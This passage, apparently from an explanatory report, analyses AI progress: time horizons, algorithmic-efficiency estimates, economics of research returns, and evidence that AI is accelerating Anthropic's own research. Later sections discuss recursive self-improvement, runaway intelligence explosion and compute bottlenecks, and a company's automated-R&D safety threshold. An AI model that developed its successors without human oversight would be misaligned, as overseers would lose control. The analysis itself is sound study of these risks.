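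If that is right, requiring higher reliability delays progress by a fixed amount of time. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of about three and a half doublings, so at the latest pace newer models would reach the same 50% mark at 80% reliability after about a year. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was no better than that of older models, which seemed to support Marcus, but Naam puts the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos, which came only months later, at four hours. The 80% figures could be too high or too low. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short ones.

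### What happens inside AI companies

Naam bases his own objection on records of real work. At Google, AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is about 16 minutes after he allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that these task lengths are 41 and 33 times shorter, respectively, than those people extrapolate from ECI scores.

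OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more detail on its research staff's tasks:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% of the time at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

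Applying METR's formula to these figures gives rough horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. There are only two data points per month, and none on short tasks, so the 80% numbers in particular could be far off. But they fit Naam's finding that reliable performance at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecast, and they are evidence against METR's expectation that the two horizons rise together, at least in ordinary, messy work.

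Much of the gap in level arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own code. METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders on code they knew, and dividing Naam's factors of 33 and 41 by that leaves a factor of roughly two to eight. Untidy work probably accounts for some of the remainder, since METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder jobs of the same length, which would hide some of the progress.

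### Rising spending and shrinking gains

El Louadi (2025) concludes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that returns on AI spending are diminishing. By his figures, annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question, so guessing earns about 25%. The Gopher model got 60% in late 2021. If scores had kept rising by 16.1 points a year, they would have passed the maximum of 100% in 2024, so the gains had to shrink whatever happened to the technology.

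A formula like the ECI's shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a model's score is 25% from guessing plus 75% times p, the chance that it knows the answer, with a = 1 and b = 0. In one case, ability rises by one unit every year. In the other, it rises by one unit in the first year, and each later yearly rise is 20% bigger than the last.

| Year | Score, steady progress | Gain | Score, accelerating progress | Gain |
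|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.2% | | 45.2% | |
| 1 | 62.5% | 17 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 2 | 79.8% | 17 | 82.6% | 20 |
| 3 | 91.1% | 11 | 95.0% | 12 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 5 | 99.1% | 4 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 2 | 99.9% | 1 |

Yearly gains shrink sharply in both cases, and in the last two years the faster-improving model gains less than the other. A slowdown would also shrink the gains, so El Louadi's figures can't show whether progress is slowing, steady or accelerating.

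He may still be right that each dollar buys less. The ECI has no fixed ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones. Its yearly gain roughly doubled around April 2024, while spending, by El Louadi's figures, rose almost fivefold between 2020 and 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but a dollar evidently bought fewer points, as one would expect from the scaling laws. Investors may not have got less for their money, though, because if every five points double the length of task a model can finish, the later points may be worth a good deal more than the earlier ones.

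## From research spending to better algorithms

Developers also pay researchers to improve their methods. In the earlier five-year example, the developer with a flat budget made most of its progress through better methods, which were assumed to improve threefold a year whether or not the budget grew. That rate is uncertain, and it may depend on the budget.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with test results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with effective amounts that rise with the year of publication, Y:

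N<sub>eff</sub> = N × e<sup>a(Y − Y₀)</sup>

D<sub>eff</sub> = D × e<sup>b(Y − Y₀)</sup>

Y₀ is a reference year, and the fit determines a and b. If a were 0.5, a model published a year later would perform as if it had 65% more parameters. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b even if models stay the same size.

By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, usually rounded to three. The interval corresponds to the two- to sixfold range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Over nine years the gain comes to about 22,000-fold, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues warn that they never saw a gain that large between any two actual models.

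Developers introduced better methods and bigger models at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also assumes that everyone's methods are equally good in a given year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI article by one of the study's authors, concedes that this could be a devastating problem, because a critic has calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. It also gives a wider confidence interval for the original estimate, 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data.

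Newer studies measure performance in other ways. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizon, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety institute MIRI, covered only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the cost of running a model, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and of competition.

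| Estimate | What stays constant | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy at predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | A capability that some model already has | 60× | |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, counting only the cost of running the model | 3× | |
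| Epoch AI's best guess | Capability, counting all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |

Several of these numbers are close to three, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that similar figures from different sources measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run may not reduce the cost of training it.

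The 60-fold figure applies to matching an existing capability, which is easier than reaching a new one because the later developer can copy known methods or distill an existing model. In an early case of distillation, the copy kept 97% of the original's abilities and needed 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

Estimates of this kind also rest on very few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If training efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve about 244 million-fold in a year.

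Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable working figure, and perhaps a low one, but nobody knows it to within a factor of two.

### Why steady progress needs growing research

Economists have a standard model of how research effort turns into better technology. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI:

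dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of methods, measured by how many times they multiply a developer's compute, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the research input, here experiment compute (the compute researchers use to test their ideas).

The exponent λ sets how much doing more research at once speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work, doubling E raises the pace by only 41%.

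The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth of A:

(dA/dt) / A ∝ E<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If β is 0, a constant research input improves methods by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same input produces half the percentage growth once methods are twice as good. Researchers find the easy improvements first, such as removing duplicate pages from the training text, and they can make each one only once.

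For methods to improve at a steady rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant, so A<sup>β</sup> must grow exactly as fast as E<sup>λ</sup>. If g<sub>A</sub> and g<sub>E</sub> are the growth rates of A and E, then βg<sub>A</sub> = λg<sub>E</sub>, or

g<sub>A</sub> = (λ/β) × g<sub>E</sub>

If research input stays constant, g<sub>E</sub> is zero, so g<sub>A</sub> falls toward zero. Methods still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. Economists call λ/β the returns to research.

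Suppose λ and β are both 1, and that experiment compute and the quality of methods have both been tripling every year. The formula then reduces to dA/dt ∝ E. If experiment compute stops growing, A rises each year by about 1.1 times its level at that point (1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3). A rises faster under a level budget because chips get cheaper. The middle column assumes, as before, that the same money buys 1.4 times as much compute each year.

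| Years from now | Methods if experiment compute stays the same | Methods on a level budget | Methods if experiment compute keeps tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 27 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 10 | 81 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 15 | 243 |

With a level budget, raw compute is 5.4 times as high after five years and methods are 15 times as good, so effective compute is about 80 times as high. In the earlier example, where methods improved threefold every year regardless of the budget, it was 1,300 times as high.

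The answer depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. If both are 0.5, ideas get harder to find more gradually, and a level budget makes methods 28 times as good in five years, rather than 15 times. But in the long run, methods on a level budget improve 1.4-fold a year in both cases.

### Chips, crops and the whole economy

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares research effort with progress in several fields. It measures research effort as spending on research and development divided by the wages of highly educated workers.

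The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, the industry's research effort rose 18-fold. By 2014, each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much growth as in 1971, a decline of 6.8% a year. Estimates of the total decline range from eightfold to 26-fold, depending on which companies' research is counted and how much of it. For Intel alone the decline is almost 350-fold, but Intel started small, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

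Chips show how far growing research can take a technology, although people often cite them as a story of decline. In 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That makes the returns to research about 5, so a comparatively small rise in funding paid for a much larger improvement.

Few other fields do so well. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s while productivity growth did not rise. Erdil and colleagues reanalyzed the data from 1948 to 2014 and got returns of about 0.25. They also could not rule out that research effort had no effect, because effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that almost anything else that grew over those years would have fitted the data too. This is a serious weakness in the evidence, but hardly a reason to think research is useless.

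**Public money.** Agriculture is a useful comparison because governments have long funded much of its research. Bloom and colleagues combined public and private spending and found that research on corn and soybean seeds rose about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by around 1.5% a year and roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Long-term funding kept the field advancing, but maintaining the same pace took more and more research. These totals can't show how much an additional public grant achieves, or how yields would have grown with private money alone.

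The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A plant breeder has to wait for a crop to grow, while an AI researcher can often test an idea on a small model in days. Yields per acre face biological limits that have no obvious counterpart in software. Public researchers usually publish what they find, whereas AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so several companies may pay to discover the same thing, which means a lower λ in the model.

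AI research has also grown much faster than plant breeding research. Research compute that triples every year grows 23-fold in less than three years, so AI could use up its easy ideas much sooner than plant breeding did. Growth this fast also can't continue for anywhere near forty years.

### What the returns are in AI

AI researchers have little data on their own field, so Erdil and colleagues studied the chess program Stockfish, whose volunteers keep unusually good records of how many tests they run each day and how much each new version improves. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, for returns of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A common shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing, would have given 2.4. The figure of 5 for chips comes from the same shortcut, which is safer there because growth was steady for decades.

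Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's training methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates the returns to research on AI efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

| Field | Returns to research (λ/β) | Research input needed to double the result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | about 5 | 1.15× |
| AI efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 1.9× |
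| OpenAI's training methods | 0.95 | 2.1× |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 2.3× |
| US economy | 0.25 | 16× |
| Seed research and crop yields | about 0.2 | about 30× |

AI research seems to have much higher returns than research in most of the economy. But Tadepalli's interval is so wide that a level budget could lead to very different rates of progress. If research input grows 1.4-fold a year, algorithms eventually get 16% better each year at the bottom of the interval and more than twice as good each year at the top. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, for which the estimates in Tadepalli's sources differ by a factor of ten. Whether returns are above or below 1 matters even more if AI systems take over the research.

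### Why research needs experiments as well as people

AI researchers have plenty of ideas, and most of the cost is in finding out which ones work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running models for users. These figures come from investor documents and include projections for the last three months of the year.

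To find out how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model OpenAI released or announced over about a year. The largest was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

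Small experiments would be much cheaper, but they can be misleading. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Researchers can also miss methods that only help more capable models. Teaching a model to reason before answering later became one of the main sources of progress, but it would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, which was too weak to benefit.

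Company accounts also suggest that compute is a larger research expense than staff. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year.

Whitfill and colleagues leave people out of their main model, which they built to forecast the effects of slower compute growth, but an appendix adds them:

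dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> (E<sup>1−α</sup> L<sup>α</sup>)<sup>λ</sup>

L is the number of researchers, and α is their weight relative to experiment compute. The appendix uses an estimate of α = 0.67 for OpenAI, which would make researchers twice as important as compute.

That would slow progress on a level budget, because chips get cheaper every year but researchers don't. Suppose the budget pays for a constant number of researchers and 40% more experiment compute each year. With returns of 0.95, methods would eventually improve by 38% a year if only compute mattered, but by 11% if α is 0.67.

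The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai give reason to doubt such a high α. Under this formula, a company that spent its research budget well would put two-thirds of it into people, but both companies spend roughly that share on compute. Their staff costs also include people who do no research, which overstates their spending on researchers, although their compute costs include final training runs as well as experiments.

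### Gains that appear only at large scale

The standard model also treats an algorithmic improvement as equally useful to everyone, whatever the size of the model they train. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models and removing well-known improvements. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Several together gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold expected from testing them one at a time. Even with generous allowances for improvements they did not test, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far below Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold.

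Two changes were different. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In these experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute, from about sixfold at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The other change was training on more text relative to the size of the model, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised.

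Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the much larger training runs of 2023 and got a total gain of 3,360-fold. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain came from the two changes that work better at larger scale. A developer with a small budget could use the same methods and get only a small part of the benefit.

Measured algorithmic progress therefore depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of modern transformer every year and invents nothing new. If the developer's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, and a researcher who used LSTMs as the baseline would report rapid algorithmic progress. A researcher who used an ordinary transformer as the baseline would report none, because the advantage would stay at twofold.

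If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the same relationship would reduce the 63% to about 12%. Level funding would therefore slow measured algorithmic progress even if researchers were as inventive as ever. Researchers might also make fewer discoveries, because an algorithm that works well only at large scale can look mediocre in the experiments a smaller budget allows. If part of the past gain came from bigger training runs, the estimates of returns to research are too high.

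The main weakness of this study is how far it extrapolates. Its largest experiments used less than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, but its conclusions are about training runs at least 10,000 times as large. The study also left out reinforcement learning and did not test better training data. Epoch AI objects that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. Epoch AI thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

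*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some direct evidence that better data has contributed more to pretraining progress than better methods. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer methods reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year. This is about half the usual estimate, partly because the models were too small to benefit from some of the methods.

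Better data helps a developer on a flat budget, since these gains appeared with very little compute. But larger models may benefit less, because they have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Most of the newer collections were also better selections from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text by filtering it.

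## AI systems that speed up AI research

The estimates of research returns so far assume people do the research, but AI systems now do a growing part of it. Researchers' salaries rarely fall, while the cost of running a given model falls whenever chips or methods improve. If models can do researchers' work, even a developer with a flat budget gets more research labor each year, and every better model helps build the next one.

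Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, in which agents running on Claude worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 combined hours, and their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

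If AI systems took over enough of AI research, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and may never reach it. Money would matter even then, because the agents and their experiments run on chips. Anthropic expects the pace of progress would then depend entirely on the supply of compute and how quickly the agents found more efficient methods.

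### What Claude does at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Claude performs best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program run four times faster.

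Choosing the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude judged the suggestions, knowing how each session turned out. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models can evidently catch some of a researcher's mistakes, but they don't yet choose better overall.

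The time taken by the rest of a job also limits how much speeding up one part can help, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes instantaneous, the researcher does the same mix of work only twice as fast. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what eight times as much code might mean for research as a whole. His simplest formula is

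U = M<sup>β</sup>

If researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI and now produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by an estimated 2.8 times. The estimate falls to about two if AI-written code is nearly twice as long for the same function and AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also be producing code that adds little and that they would not have written by hand. Kwa estimates an increase of about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

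### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. By October, staff using the company's best internal model put the figure at around twelve, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

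METR gives these answers very little weight. The October figure came from informal polls on the company's Slack, which people answered without much thought, and employees feeling twelve times as productive doesn't mean the company moves twelve times as fast. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

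METR's caution comes partly from its own experiment. Between February and June 2025, it randomly decided whether experienced open-source programmers could use AI on each of their tasks. The programmers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's earlier finding that AI slowed programmers down is out of date because the tools have improved so much, but METR has struggled to replace it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results of a larger trial that began in August 2025. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They probably benefit most from it, so the trial would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Some participants ran several agents at once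 and could not say how long any one task had taken.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

How fast a company's models improve is a better measure of whether AI is speeding up its research than how busy its staff feel. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined whether the pace of improvement had changed at Anthropic and why. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data.

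The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, equivalent to about two years of the company's earlier progress in one. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends on how METR analyzes the benchmarks and which models it includes.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
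|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, including new unreleased models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without those models | 1.7× |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2× |

METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. That is their judgment, whereas the interval in the first row comes from a statistical calculation. Most of the alternative analyses gave a figure close to two, according to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit. The figure is lower when other developers are included, which could mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or had tuned its models less closely to the tests.

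These figures all cover well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But scores on such an index sometimes lag behind what models achieve. For example, AI's mathematics scores have hardly accelerated, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

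METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had persuaded METR. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR has no obvious reason to exaggerate, but its own team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

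The finding also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the earlier pace of progress. In August the company said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the statement was narrowly true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold.

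### Is AI the cause?

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Some of the evidence is public. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude carried out from start to finish, under supervision, rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. But Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

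Mythos Preview was one of the largest steps forward, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic as saying that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. Anthropic had interviewed the researchers, who said they had made the advances without much help from AI. The company released the model in April 2026, half a year into the acceleration, so AI assistance probably explains the later months much better than the earlier ones.

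Toby Ord points out that Mythos also came from a much bigger training run, which tends to produce a single jump in ability. When he allows for such a jump in the analysis, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's figure for all developers is the same but comes from a different calculation. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores are just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. This is a fair reply, but outsiders can't check it.

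The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace also doubled once, about a year later, so it may simply have adopted the same technique late.

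This would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers. 80,000 Hours objects that a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so this doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation. METR had access to Anthropic's records on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, which is a reason to favor its conclusion, though the public evidence alone leaves the question open.

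### What the finding on compute means

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute growth had not sped up enough to explain it. This does not mean that Anthropic no longer needs more compute.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 12-fold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, so effective compute would grow 144-fold. If compute still grew fourfold, methods would have to improve 36-fold instead of threefold. The faster pace would come entirely from methods, but compute would still contribute a factor of four every year. If the budget levelled off and compute grew only 1.4-fold, effective compute would grow about 50-fold, even if methods somehow still improved 36-fold.

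They probably wouldn't, because researchers also need compute for experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much extra labor the finding implies. She estimates that methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Ideas also get used up faster, so she guesses that the increase in labor is now about tenfold. That is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but the polls are so weak that the match could easily be a coincidence.

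Anthropic may have increased its experiment compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have far more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy the machines to test them. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in methods is proportional to

(labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>

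Tripling the pace takes 7.4 times as much labor if research compute stays the same, but only three times as much if compute also triples. In that case, labor contributes 55% of the gain. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives 44%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share at less than half.

Tadepalli's argument is plausible, and he accepts METR's result. He had earlier tested it with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced. But research compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, so it explains part of the acceleration only if it then grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year on average since 2023, but that average can't show whether growth sped up after October 2025. If Tadepalli is right, AI labor made spending on compute more productive without replacing it.

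### Would scarce compute stop a runaway acceleration?

In the standard model of research, A is the quality of methods, λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a constant number of chips. Methods that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth of A is then

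(dA/dt) / A ∝ A<sup>λ − β</sup>

If λ is greater than β, so that the return to research, λ/β, is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any increase in spending. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. With β = 1.25, each takes 19% longer, so progress gradually slows. Tadepalli's separate estimate of the return for AI efficiency is close to 1 but too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below it.

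This version of the model leaves out experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally and the supply of compute is fixed, research input grows only with the square root of A. Returns would then have to exceed 2 for runaway acceleration, and 2 is near the top of the estimated range. Runaway acceleration on a flat budget therefore depends heavily on whether more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

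Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which says how easily one input can replace another. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that keeps its costs down will use about 20% more compute per researcher if σ is 2, but only about 5% more if σ is 0.5. A common formula for research output Y is

Y = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

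L is labor and K is experiment compute. Both start at 1, and in the table only labor increases.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is below 1, adding labor can raise output only up to a limit, which depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research, while at 0.8 it could multiply the pace by 16.

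Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that scarce compute need not stop a runaway acceleration, at least in its early stages. Economists have mostly estimated σ for ordinary industries, over modest changes in labor and capital, and he doubts those estimates apply to an enormous increase in the amount and quality of research labor. AI systems doing research could plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small models. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson adds that progress has not slowed even though labs can't run many more experiments on the largest models than they used to, because those models have grown so fast.

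His reply works best if small experiments are informative. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out whether they are. They looked at how the mix of compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

Two ways of fitting the data give very different values of σ, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. The first counts all research compute equally. Labs used far more of it per researcher as it got cheaper, which gives a σ well above 1, so AI labor could largely replace extra compute. The second measures research compute relative to the size of the leading models, on the assumption that only experiments near that size are useful. Those models grew about as fast as the labs' compute, so the number of such experiments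 per researcher barely changed as compute got cheaper. That gives a σ close to zero, which implies that extra labor would achieve almost nothing without more compute.

We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right, because they cover only four companies, and wages, prices and model sizes all changed together. Other evidence is mixed. The transformer's growing advantage at larger scale supports the second version, while Patel and Han's gains from better data in very small models support the first. The truth is probably between them and varies by type of research, but even the middle of that range includes both a modest speed-up and a very large one.

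METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would stop progress at Anthropic within the next twelve months. It is not confident in this view of the bottlenecks, which it changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic was also still buying compute very quickly, so METR could not observe what AI researchers would achieve at a developer whose compute had stopped growing.

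## Whether the money will keep coming

Anthropic can keep buying compute because its revenue is growing faster than its compute costs. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose nearly fivefold to $9.9 billion. Its revenue for each dollar spent on compute rose from about 67 cents to $1.71 over that year.

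### Progress brings in the money that pays for progress

A better model attracts customers. As revenue grows, lenders and shareholders expect further revenue, and the developer uses their money to pay for compute for its next model. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more than its compute could supply, so new machines can bring in revenue immediately and help produce a better model later.

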